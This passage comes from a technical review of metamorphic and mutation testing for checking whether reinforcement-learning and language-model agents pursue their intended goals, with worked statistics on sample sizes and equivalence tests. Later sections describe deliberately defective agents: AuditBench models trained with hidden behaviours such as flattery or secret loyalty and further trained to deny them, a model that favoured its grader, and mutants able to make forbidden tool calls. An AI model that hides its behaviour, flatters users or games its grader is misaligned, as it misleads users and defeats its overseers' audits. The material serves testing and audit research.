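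Comparing policies and comparing states each did better in a different domain. In Blocksworld, a block-stacking task, the basic comparison of policies found a better plan than the agent's for 65.3% of the states from which the agent reached the goal, while the metamorphic comparison of states did so for 0.3%. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the figures were 4.8% for comparing policies and 28.2% for comparing states. Combining both approaches with search did at least as well as either in both domains.

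This is weaker evidence about goals than a relaxation. It shows that a network of the same design could have done better from that state, but not that the tested agent had the ability. The other versions may also share the agent's mistakes. If every version of the CoinRun agent had learned to run right, comparing them would not have revealed that they were ignoring the coin. Comparing versions would be more informative if an early version went for the coin and a later one ran past it, because the tester would know roughly when the behaviour changed.

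### Detours that save time

An agent can also reach its goal by a wasteful route. In *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025), Wu, Tang and colleagues looked for such routes in four models that control a robot in simulated homes. In one test, the robot took 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the researchers gave it an extra place to visit on the way.

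That breaks the rule MetaSpace used for distances, that a detour is never shorter. If C is the cost of a route from A to the target T, and B is a stop on the way, then

C(A → B) + C(B → T) ≥ C(A → T).

The team tested this and three similar relations. In each, the edit should not save any steps, so a shorter follow-up run counts as a violation. They left out pairs in which the robot failed either task.

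| Relation | Edit | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| A detour should not save steps | Send the robot towards another object for the first quarter of the run | 33.6% |
| A replaced action should not save steps | Swap the middle action for a very different one, then let the robot continue | 20.3% |
| A stricter condition should not save steps | Narrow the camera's field of view | 36.9% |
| A cosmetic change should not save steps | Change the materials or the lighting | 37.0% |

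The overall average was 31.9%, compared with 27.3% for the best of six existing methods. The researchers had selected the most extreme edits available, such as the detour farthest from the original path. Without that selection, the average was 27.6%. Larger edits were more effective here, although Eniser's team recommends smaller ones. One likely reason is that these edits don't reliably make the task harder.

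Wu and colleagues give examples of this. Dimmer light made a bed stand out from its surroundings, and the robot found it in 44 steps instead of 149. A narrower view made a chair fill more of the picture, so the robot recognised it sooner. In another run, a detour took the robot through more of the home, and it used what it had seen to find a shorter way to a pillow.

The rule about detours is certain to hold only for an agent that knows where everything is, and these robots had to search. Suppose the bed is in the left-hand room in 80% of homes and in the right-hand room in the rest. A sensible robot looks on the left first. In the other 20% of homes, an edit that sends it to the right will shorten its route, and the test will record a violation even though the robot made the best choice it could. Cosmetic changes have a similar problem. If new lighting randomly made each route slightly longer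 or shorter, about half of the follow-up runs would be shorter. As long as the edit didn't open up a new route, a violation shows that a shorter one existed, but not that the robot should have found it.

Wasted steps are also weak evidence against the goal hypothesis, since the robot reached its target in every pair that the team compared. They are stronger evidence if they follow a pattern. A robot that wanders through a different room each time is probably searching badly. If it keeps passing through the kitchen on its way to the bed, even in homes where it has already seen the bed, the tester can record a rival explanation and test it by running the robot in the same homes with the kitchen door closed.

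## Running the tests on agents that vary from run to run

Suppose an agent reaches its goal in 77% of runs, and an edit doesn't affect its behaviour. The agent will succeed in the source test and fail the follow-up test in about 18% of pairs (0.77 × 0.23). A tester who counts each of these pairs as a violation will wrongly conclude that the agent responds to the edit. For such an agent, a metamorphic relation has to compare sets of runs. Before comparing source runs with follow-up runs, the tester chooses a measure of behaviour, finds out how much it varies when nothing has changed, and decides how large a difference would matter.

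Many studies skip most of these steps. Zheng and colleagues note that metamorphic tests of language models often run each input only once or a few times. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), there is still no comprehensive framework for handling randomness across an agent's model, tools, memory and surroundings. But the statistics a tester needs are mostly old and fairly simple.

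### Choosing what to compare

If an agent on the 5-by-5 grid picks at random among six equally short routes, two runs with the same setup will follow different routes five times out of six. A relation that requires the same path would therefore fail 83% of the time even when nothing has been edited, although every run reaches the goal in the same number of moves.

| Measure | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
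|---|---|---|
| Final state | Whether the agent brought about the outcome | Misses anything the tester didn't think to check |
| Cost, such as moves or tokens | Wasted effort | Can vary widely for reasons unrelated to the goal |
| Action frequencies | Habits, such as always going right | Ignores where and in what order the agent acted |
| Full path | Detours and stops along the way | Treats equally good routes as different |

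Most goal hypotheses are about where the agent ends up, so the final state is usually the best main measure. The other measures help explain differences in the final state. If the edit rotates the environment, the tester has to apply the same rotation to the actions before comparing their frequencies.

Comparing only averages can hide a change. An agent that always takes 10 moves has the same average as one that takes 5 moves half the time and 15 the other half. In *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (2007), Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues fed random numbers to a mathematical function and its mutants. Testing the output's average exposed 111 mutants, testing its variance exposed 150, and testing both exposed 194.

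### Different wording, same final state

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied the final-state measure to agents that use software tools. It treats two wordings of a task as equivalent if they should produce the same final system state. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob and two flights are available, the records should end up showing Bob with a confirmed seat on the cheaper one. The agent may search in any order and reply in any words.

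The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each task has an original version, a lightly edited version with synonyms and different date formats, and a more heavily edited version with irrelevant details, corrections and paraphrases. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures. Half the runs included simulated faults, such as tools that timed out. Gupta ran every combination twice, for a total of 480 runs per model.

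Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) with the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the heaviest edits. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gupta gives no margin of error. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's drop would be about 3 to 14 points, so the drop is probably real. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 160 runs cover only 20 tasks, and repeating a task shows little about how the agent would do on others. Gupta also concludes that ReAct is more robust than Reflexion, but under the heaviest edits ReAct succeeded in only three more runs out of 80 (72 against 69).

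The rule is only as reliable as the check on the final state. In the flight example, the check covers only whether Bob has a confirmed seat on the right flight, so an agent that also booked him on the other one would pass. To test for a goal, the tester should check every part of the final state that would be different if a rival explanation were true.

### Statistical metamorphic testing

Guderlei and Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 for programs with random output. As Yoo explains in *Metamorphic Testing of Stochastic Optimisation*, the tester runs the program N times on the original input and N times on the edited one. A statistical test then checks whether the two sets of outputs could have the same average. If the test rejects equal averages, the program fails.

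Yoo tried the method on a program that chooses which features to include in the next release of a product without exceeding a budget. The program searches by making random changes to its current choice. The order of the feature list should not affect the quality of the result, so Yoo ran each version of the program 30 times on the original list and 30 times on a shuffled one. Of 96 mutants, 10 behaved just like the original. The test caught between 24 and 50 of the other 86, depending on the problem. A time limit caught 22 of these because they never finished running, so the statistical comparison caught between 2 and 28 of the remaining 64.

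Some of the misses were not caused by too few runs. Two mutants searched almost at random, and each passed on eight of the nine problems because shuffling the list does not affect a random search. The random walker passed the invariance tests on the small grid for the same reason.

Other misses may be due to the rule for passing a program. Yoo counted a program as correct when the test found no difference, but 30 runs may be too few to find one. Guderlei and colleagues point out that an ordinary statistical test limits the risk of failing a correct program, but not the more serious risk of passing a faulty one. They controlled both risks by repeating the whole test 501 times and taking the majority result. This required about 250,000 executions, which is feasible for a quick calculation but not for most agents.

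### How much identical runs differ

Before making any edit, the tester should run the source test repeatedly to measure how much the results vary. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation for coding agents in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They combined three openly available models with two sets of supporting software and ran each agent ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, at two settings of the model's randomness, for a total of 60,000 runs.

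The best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and the setting. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 15.5% of them every time and 52.9% at least once, so its results would vary on 37% of the tasks.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how freely a model departs from the most likely next token, doesn't remove the variation between runs. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still cause differences, and the success rates varied about as much as before. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then worded a sentence differently. One run then searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug. A temperature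 of 0 can also change the agent's ability. One agent solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0, so its behaviour at 0 is a poor guide to its behaviour in normal use.

Repeated source runs also let the tester compare full paths. The tester measures the average distance between pairs of source runs and between a source run and a follow-up run. If the edit has no effect, the two averages should be about equal. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the labels "source" and "follow-up" among the runs many times and recomputes the gap each time. This is better than guessing a threshold in metres, which may not exceed the noise.

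The tester should do the source and follow-up runs in random order over the same period. Companies sometimes update the models on their servers without notice, so if all the source runs happen on Monday and all the follow-up runs on Wednesday, an update in between could look like an effect of the edit. The tester should also clear the agent's memory between runs, because the usual formulas only hold if one run doesn't influence the next.

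In a simulator, the tester can remove some of the noise by giving both runs of a pair the same random seed, so that a car meets the same traffic in each. However, Guderlei and colleagues warn that runs with the same seed are comparable only as long as the program draws its random numbers in the same order. If the car takes a different turning after the edit, a number that would have set the speed of a lorry may instead determine when a pedestrian appears. Giving traffic, pedestrians and weather separate sequences of random numbers reduces this problem.

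A tester usually has no such control over a language model on a company's server, but can still pair runs by task. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some tasks being harder than others.

Training is another source of variation in agents trained by reinforcement learning, because two policies trained in the same way may behave differently. A thousand runs of one policy show only how that policy behaves, so to test a claim about a training method, the tester has to train several agents and compare them. *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* uses statistical metamorphic testing on networks that start training from random weights, so that testers don't have to fix the seed.

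### When 80 successes become 74

An agent reaches its goal in 80 of 100 source runs and 74 of 100 follow-up runs. The difference is −6 points, with a standard error of

√(0.80 × 0.20/100 + 0.74 × 0.26/100) ≈ 0.059,

or 5.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is −6 ± 1.96 × 5.9, or from about −18 to +6 points. It includes zero, so the data don't show a violation. It also includes a drop of 17 points, so they don't show invariance either. A tester who reports "no significant difference" and records a pass is treating a lack of evidence as a result, and the non-significant differences in the maze study by Arghal and colleagues leave the same gap.

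To show invariance, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least that large until the data show otherwise. It combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop as large as the margin and one to rule out a rise of the same size. Both succeed at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. In the example, this interval runs from about −16 to +4 points, so the agent does not pass with a margin of 5 points, which requires an interval between −5 and +5.

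The number of runs needed per condition, if the edit truly has no effect, is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × V / m²,

where m is the margin and V is the variance of the difference between one source run and one follow-up run. The number 1.645 cuts off the top 5% of a normal distribution. It appears once for the 5% level and once for 90% power, because the 10% risk of missing a true equivalence is split between the two tests. For separate sets of runs with a success rate p near 77%, V = 2p(1 − p) ≈ 0.354. With a margin of 5 points,

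n ≈ 10.82 × 0.354 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,530.

The tester therefore needs about 1,530 source runs and 1,530 follow-up runs. If the edit actually lowers success by 2 points, the tester needs about 3,400 runs per condition to show that the drop is smaller than 5 points.

For paired runs, V is approximately the share of pairs in which one run succeeds and the other fails. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared language models with their compressed copies on the same test questions. In the median comparison, 12% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse.

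| Margin | Runs per condition, unpaired | Pairs needed if 12% disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9,600 | 3,250 |
| 5 points | 1,530 | 520 |
| 10 points | 380 | 130 |
| 20 points | 96 | 33 |

The saving will often be smaller for agents, because their results vary even when nothing changes. Suppose the 77% is an average over two equally common kinds of task, with success rates of 99% and 55%. If the runs vary independently within each task, about 26% of pairs will disagree, and a margin of 5 points requires about 1,110 pairs.

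Singh also published tables of required sample sizes, but the sizes are too low. The formula used to calculate them gives each of the two tests a 20% chance of missing a true equivalence. Both tests have to succeed, so the chance of detecting a true equivalence is about 60%, not the stated 80%.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving the success rate almost the same. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but 9.1% of the answers were right in the first version and wrong in the second, and 8.5% were the other way round. An edit could help an agent on grids where the goal is on the right and hurt it where the goal is on the left. The tester should report how many pairs changed in each direction and compare those counts with the counts from pairs of unedited runs.

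### Setting the margin

The tester should choose and justify the margin before seeing the data, because the required number of runs depends heavily on it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the groups of models it compares differ by 30 to 48 points. Both papers also give results for other margins, so readers can see whether the choice matters.

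A difference can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which gives language models puzzles in English and Korean, finds a significant difference between the languages for four models. But the largest difference is 4.8 points, and all four models pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

For a goal hypothesis, the margin should depend on what the rival explanations predict. If the edit in the example moved only the lamp, a lamp-follower's success rate would fall from 80% to almost nothing, so a margin of 20 points is small enough to exclude it. The 100 runs per condition are enough because the interval from −16 to +4 lies inside that margin. But an agent that follows the lamp in one run out of ten and otherwise seeks the goal would lose only about 8 points and would probably pass too. If testers need to rule out that agent, they need a smaller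 margin and more runs. They can also calibrate their thresholds on agents with known defects.

Change relations usually need far fewer runs, because showing that a large effect exists takes fewer runs than ruling out a small one. Suppose the tester instead moved the goal to column 3, row 5, and the agent reached it in four moves in 74 of 100 runs. The 95% interval for its success rate would be about 65% to 82%. The random walker would do this about 2% of the time and the other four rivals never would, so ten runs might have been enough.

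### Testing many relations

A thorough test of a goal hypothesis may involve 20 relations. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

An agent that satisfies all 20 relations will therefore appear to violate at least one of them 64% of the time.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests and require a p-value below 0.0025 from each. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that is not below its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.0026 and 0.01, the tester reports two violations under Holm's method, because 0.0026 is just below 0.05/19, but only one under Bonferroni.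 Neither method requires the tests to be independent, so the tester can compare the follow-up runs of all 20 edits with the same large set of source runs.

Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple testing if the tester will accept the hypothesis only when all 20 tests show invariance, because one failure blocks the conclusion. But if each test has 90% power and the tests are independent, an agent that satisfies all 20 relations will pass every test only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). To raise that chance, the tester can use more runs, wider margins or fewer relations. Choosing a few relations that each rule out a different rival hypothesis usually requires the least testing.

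### Cost, early stopping and tools

Showing invariance within 5 points takes about 3,060 runs in the unpaired example. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15, so testing a single relation would cost roughly $15,000 to $46,000. Simple tasks cost far less. Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models, took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about 3 cents per run.

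Stopping early can save money, but only with a test designed for it. If a tester checks the results of an ordinary test five times during testing and stops as soon as they are significant, the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Bhardwaj instead uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every run.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent's success rate is still 90% after an edit or has fallen to 80%, and will accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. A running score starts at zero. Each success adds ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −0.12, and each failure adds ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.69. The tester stops and accepts 90% if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) ≈ −2.25, or reports a drop if it rises to ln(0.90/0.05) ≈ 2.89. Twenty successes in a row are enough to accept 90%, and five failures in a row are enough to report a drop. The test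 takes about 54 runs on average if the true rate is 90% or 80%, and about 80 if it is in between, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed size. The tester also has to treat the original 90% as known, which requires a large set of source runs first.

AgentAssay, the tool Bhardwaj describes, can also return "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a failure. If an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of runs, the verdict is inconclusive after 50 and 100 runs, and a pass after 200. AgentAssay can also compare summaries of the agent's whole behaviour, such as which tools it used. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this detected 86% of changes where comparing success rates detected none. But an agent may change how it uses tools and still have the same goal.

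*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) provides an open-source tool for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning. Gimitest wraps around an existing simulated environment and lets the tester insert code before and after the standard functions that start a new run and carry out each action. On the small grid, the tester could move the goal just after each run starts, record the agent's position after every move, and save the results for comparison.

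Gross and colleagues used Gimitest to apply the relaxation test from Eniser's team to a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart. They made the task easier by starting the pole closer to upright, and found over 100 violations. Gimitest runs and records such tests, but the tester still has to supply the edit, the relation and the rule for reaching a verdict. It can't yet run tests in parallel, which is a serious limitation because one relation may need thousands of runs.

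## Checking the tests with deliberately defective agents

An agent that passes every relation may be pursuing its goal, or the relations may be too weak to expose what it is doing instead. Testers can measure this weakness by running the same relations on mutants, agents with a deliberate defect. If a tester makes M mutants, of which E behave just like the original and K violate at least one relation, then

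mutation score = K / (M − E).

### Every edit on the small grid

The five rivals of the goal-seeker on the 5-by-5 grid are convenient mutants because the tester knows exactly how each one picks its moves. The table shows the results for six edits from earlier sections. If the goal hypothesis is correct, the agent should do as well as before in the first three rows, take a shortest route to the goal in the next two, and do no worse in the last.

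| Edit | Replayer | Always-right agent | Lamp-follower | Opposite-square agent | Random walker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour for the outer edge | missed | missed | missed | missed | missed | 0/5 |
| Lamp alone moves to column 3, row 5 | missed | missed | detected | missed | missed | 1/5 |
| Quarter turn of the whole layout | detected | detected | missed | missed | missed | 2/5 |
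| Wall at column 3, row 3 | detected | detected | missed | missed | detected | 3/5 |
| Goal alone moves to column 3, row 5 | detected | detected | detected | detected | detected | 5/5 |
| Start moves to column 5, row 2 | detected | detected | missed | detected | missed | 3/5 |

Recolouring the edge detects none of the mutants, and moving the goal without the lamp detects all five. If the lamp moves with the goal, the test detects only four, because the lamp-follower passes. If the goal moves only to column 3, row 3, which is on the old route, the test detects one.

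The next table gives the score of every combination of the six edits. Recolouring never changes a score, so the table leaves it out of the combinations.

| Edits in the set | Score |
|---|---|
| Recolouring only | 0/5 |
| Lamp | 1/5 |
| Quarter turn | 2/5 |
| Wall, or closer start | 3/5 |
| Quarter turn with one of lamp, wall or closer start | 3/5 |
| Two of lamp, wall and closer start, with or without the quarter turn | 4/5 |
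| Lamp, wall and closer start, with or without the quarter turn | 5/5 |
| Any set that includes the moved goal | 5/5 |

The three invariance relations together score only 3/5. They would score 4/5 if the tester also required a good success rate in the source test, because that would catch the random walker. The quarter turn is redundant once the set includes the wall or the closer start, since each catches both the replayer and the always-right agent.

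A perfect score means only that the test exposes every mutant on the list. If the tester adds the agent that has memorised one route for each goal position, moving the goal won't expose it. That edit now scores 5/6, and the tester needs another edit, such as the wall, to reach 6/6.

The goal hypothesis determines which mutants count as equivalent to the original. On grids where the lamp always stands at the goal, the lamp-follower does as well as the goal-seeker, so the tester should leave the lamp-follower out of the score if the hypothesis covers only such grids. If the hypothesis also covers grids where the lamp and the goal are apart, the tester should include the lamp-follower, even if it was indistinguishable from a goal-seeker in training.

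The score also doesn't measure false alarms, so a relation that every agent violates would score 5/5. *GENMORPH* (Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that searches for metamorphic relations automatically, aiming for no false alarms and as few missed faults as possible. The paper defines a false alarm as a pair of correct outputs that violates the relation. For example, a relation requiring kᵉ to differ from kᵉ⁻¹ works for most whole numbers but raises a false alarm when k is 1. On the grid, the tester can look for false alarms by running several goal-seekers that choose differently among equally short routes. If any of them violates a relation, that relation is wrong.

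### Telling a defect from an unlucky training run

The grid agents follow fixed rules, but a trained mutant may do badly because of its random seed rather than its defect. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for deciding when a test has detected a mutant.

Their tool, RLMutation, introduces 11 kinds of defect based on catalogues of programmers' real mistakes, such as failing to record the end of an episode. They used two simulated tasks, LunarLander and CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), and three learning algorithms. For each combination they trained 20 healthy agents and 20 agents with each applicable defect.

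The first rule pairs each defective agent with a healthy one, and detects the defect if the defective agent earns less than 90% of its partner's reward in at least 80% of pairs. The second applies a statistical test to the rewards of the two groups. The third detects the defect if defective agents differ from healthy ones by more than healthy agents differ among themselves. The rules often gave different results. When the team added noise to the rewards used to train one algorithm in CartPole, only 25% of the pairs fell below the 90% limit, so the first rule missed the defect, but the second detected it.

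The third rule detected the most defects, which Tambon and colleagues regard as an improvement. It may also raise more false alarms, because it repeatedly draws ten agents from the same 20, and an ordinary test treats these overlapping samples as independent. Applying the rule to two groups of healthy agents would show how often it raises a false alarm.

Their results on altered environments are more useful for testing goals. In CartPole, the team varied the masses of the cart and the pole, stopping at about the point where healthy agents began to earn different rewards. With one algorithm, the second rule had missed four defects in the training environment. It detected three of them in three of four test environments, and the fourth in none. In LunarLander, a change to the policy network showed up under weaker gravity but not stronger gravity.

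Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *μPRL*, went through 2,787 items from programming forums and code repositories and sorted the mistakes they found into 48 types. One type is giving a terminal state a nonzero potential, the error described earlier. They derived 15 kinds of mutant from these types and built eight of them, including agents with too little training and agents with the wrong discount factor.

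Thomas and colleagues train ten healthy and ten defective agents in pairs that share a random seed. A statistical test then compares the number of successes within each pair, and a mutant counts as detected if at least half the pairs differ significantly. Pairs in which the defective agent did better don't count. They also exclude trivial mutants, which fail in more than 90% of the training situations where their healthy partners succeed.

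That exclusion matters because easy mutants make poor tests look good. The team compared two sets of tests. The weak set used starting positions that the healthy agent handled comfortably, and the strong set used ones that a program had picked as likely to cause failures. With one algorithm on LunarLander, the weak set scored 0.08 and the strong set 0.73, though some of the gap arose because the strong set was twice as large. On RLMutation's mutants for the same algorithm and task, both sets scored 0.83, so those scores could not be used to tell which set was better.

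Thomas and colleagues also discard a mutant as probably equivalent if it does about as well as the original in the situations used for training. By that standard, an agent that always runs right in CoinRun is equivalent to one that seeks the coin, because both succeed in the training levels. Someone testing for goals needs to keep that mutant, and RLMutation's results suggest looking for it in altered environments.

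### High scores on broken agents

Li, Zheng and colleagues, in *MDPMORPH* (2025), measured how well metamorphic relations detect defective agents. They trained one agent each for the control tasks CartPole, LunarLander and BipedalWalker, then made 160 mutants of each agent by damaging its trained network, for instance by adding noise to its weights or switching off a layer. They used 80 of these to help set the thresholds and the other 80 to evaluate nine relations.

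| What the tester changes | What should hold | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds slight noise to the starting state | The first action stays about the same | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Shifts the starting state slightly | The first action stays about the same | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Rescales the starting state slightly | The first action stays about the same | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
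| Lets one of two runs go on longer | The longer run earns more reward | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Adds slight noise to the starting state | The last few states stay about the same | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Shifts the starting state slightly | The last few states stay about the same | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Rescales the starting state slightly | The last few states stay about the same | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
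| Nothing | The whole sequence of states stays about the same | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nothing | The sequence of rewards stays about the same | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average | | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The figures are the average share of the 80 evaluation mutants that each relation detected. Every mutant violated at least one relation, and 149 of the 240 violated all nine. Li and colleagues concluded from this that none of the mutants was equivalent to the original.

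A program set the thresholds for "about the same". It started each threshold at zero and ran the original agent on 4,000 test cases, widening the threshold after each violation and narrowing it slightly otherwise. With the final thresholds, the original agent had no violations in ten further sets of 100 test cases. A mutant counts as detected if it fails even one case in a set, so a single violation by the original agent would be a false alarm. Ten sets without one are encouraging, but they are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26% per set, at 95% confidence.

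This procedure also treats the original agent's behaviour as correct. Li and colleagues therefore say the trained thresholds are suitable only for regression testing, which checks whether a later version has become worse. If the original agent had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, the program would have fitted the thresholds to that behaviour, and the agent would have passed.

The mutants were also easy to detect. The original agents completed 95% of their tasks in CartPole, 96% in LunarLander and 90% in BipedalWalker, while the median mutant completed 0%, 53% and 0%. Flagging every mutant that completed fewer tasks than the original would have caught 76, 80 and 75 of the 80 mutants in each environment, which is about as good as the best of the nine relations. Many of the mutants were plainly broken, though a few of these differences may be due to chance.

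The last relation in the table, which has the most consistent scores, only compares repeated runs from the same start. In CartPole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up, so this relation checks whether the pole stays up for about as long in both runs. A good agent usually keeps it up until the time limit, but when a damaged agent drops it depends on the random disturbances, so the run lengths differ.

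This is a reasonable test of steadiness, but the always-right agent on the small grid would pass because it is perfectly steady. So would a capable agent that pursued the wrong goal in the same way every time. None of the nine relations distinguishes pursuing a goal from pursuing something that usually accompanies it. The high detection rates therefore give no reason to expect that these relations would have caught the CoinRun agent.

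Li and colleagues left out mutants made by changing the training, because each retraining took about an hour and a half and the results were hard to reproduce. Yet changing the training is the most natural way to produce an agent that is good at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Capable agents with a known defect

To check a test of goals, the tester needs mutants that succeed in the source tests about as often as the original agent but differ from it in one known way. The difference may be a habit such as always going right, reliance on a cue such as the lamp, or a substitute goal such as fighting monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. In CoinRun, the tester can train one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another with coins in random places for comparison.

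Partial defects show how sensitive the tests are. Suppose an agent normally succeeds in 80% of runs but sometimes follows the lamp, and always fails when it does so after the lamp has moved. The tester compares 100 runs before the move with 100 runs after it, using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level.

| Share of runs in which the agent follows the lamp | Success rate after the lamp moves | Chance of detecting the drop |
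|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | about 26% |
| 20% | 64% | about 73% |
| 50% | 40% | almost 100% |

A tester who tried only the full lamp-follower would get a perfect score and would not learn that the tests usually miss the mildest of these three defects.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models that could serve as mutants. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. Further training, by one of two methods, made each model less likely to admit to its behaviour.

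The team then had another AI model investigate each of them and make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations that used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% of those that added the best extra tool, which produced varied texts for the investigated model to continue. The results revealed a problem that would affect any mutation score, although these were not metamorphic tests. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of investigations of models trained on documents, but it helped much less with those trained on conversations. A tester who makes every mutant in the same way may be measuring how well the tests detect traces of the training method.

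Testers also have to check that a mutant has its defect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used a stricter standard on 13 AuditBench models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half the prompts meant to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the unmodified Qwen3-14B had to lie entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven of the 13 passed.

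This can change a mutation score a lot. If a test flagged six of the 13 models, its raw score would be 46%, but if all six were among the seven verified models, its score on real defects would be 86%. The model that Højmark and colleagues trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on most coding tasks, so it would need the same kind of check.

### Editing an agent's set-up

Training mutants is expensive, and impossible when a company offers its model only as a service. Bhardwaj's testing tool, AgentAssay, instead makes mutants by editing what surrounds the model or replacing the model.

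| Part of the agent | Ways of altering it |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Substitute a synonym, reorder the instructions, add irrelevant text, delete an instruction |
| Tools | Remove a tool, reorder the list of tools, make a tool's description misleading |
| Model | Swap in a comparable model, or an older or weaker one |
| Context | Cut it short, add irrelevant passages, reorder its parts |

The tests detect a mutant if their verdict changes, if the success rate changes by a significant and large enough amount, or if the agent's behaviour changes in some other way, such as which tools it uses. If a fixed number of runs shows no significant difference, AgentAssay treats the mutant as equivalent and excludes it from the score. Bhardwaj admits that this may inflate the score by excluding real but subtle defects.

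Several of these alterations are unsuitable for testing goals. Synonyms, reordering and irrelevant text are typical invariance edits, so if the tests flag an agent altered in one of these ways, that may be a false alarm. Removing a tool or using a weaker model mainly reduces the agent's ability. Deleting an instruction comes closer to changing the agent's goal, if the instruction states that goal.

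A tester can also write a substitute goal into the prompt. In Gupta's flight-booking task, the tester could tell one copy of the agent to book the cheapest flight and another to book the first flight listed. The two copies book the same flight whenever the cheapest one is listed first. Tests that reorder the flights should detect the second copy. Such mutants take very little work to make, but an agent that follows a written instruction may behave differently from one that acquired the same goal in training.

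Bhardwaj also offers a theorem that relates the mutation score τ to the chance of detecting a real deterioration in an agent:

P(detection) ≥ τ · (1 − e^(−δ/δ₀)),

where δ is the size of the deterioration and δ₀ the typical effect of a single mutation. If τ is 0.8 and δ equals δ₀, the chance is at least 51%. The theorem assumes that complicated faults are coupled to simple ones, so that tests which catch the simple faults tend to catch the complicated ones too. Bhardwaj notes that nobody has validated this for agents on a large scale, and left experiments with deliberately introduced deteriorations for a later version of the paper. The assumption seems especially doubtful for a wrong goal, which need not resemble any combination of small changes to prompts and tools.

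In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) measured mutation scores for tests of ten systems built on language models. In each system, several agents pass requests to one another, and each agent has its own permitted and forbidden tools. They made 1,084 mutants by changing which agents could pass work to which others, which tools an agent could use, or an agent's instructions. They then tried three sets of tests meant to resemble common practice: a developer's quick checks, a random sample, and tests of whole tasks.

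Of the first three sets of tests, the quick checks did best. They detected 71.7% of the mutants that changed how the agents worked together, but only 55.9% of those that could make a forbidden tool call. The other two sets detected 40.1% and 50.3% of the mutants that could make a forbidden call. A fourth set, with a test for every permitted and every forbidden action, detected every mutant, but this was guaranteed because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted only mutants that this set could expose.

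Ordinary tasks rarely give an agent a reason to use a forbidden tool, so a mutant without that restriction often behaves normally. A mutant with a substitute goal also often behaves normally on ordinary tasks, so the tests have to include situations where it can achieve that goal.

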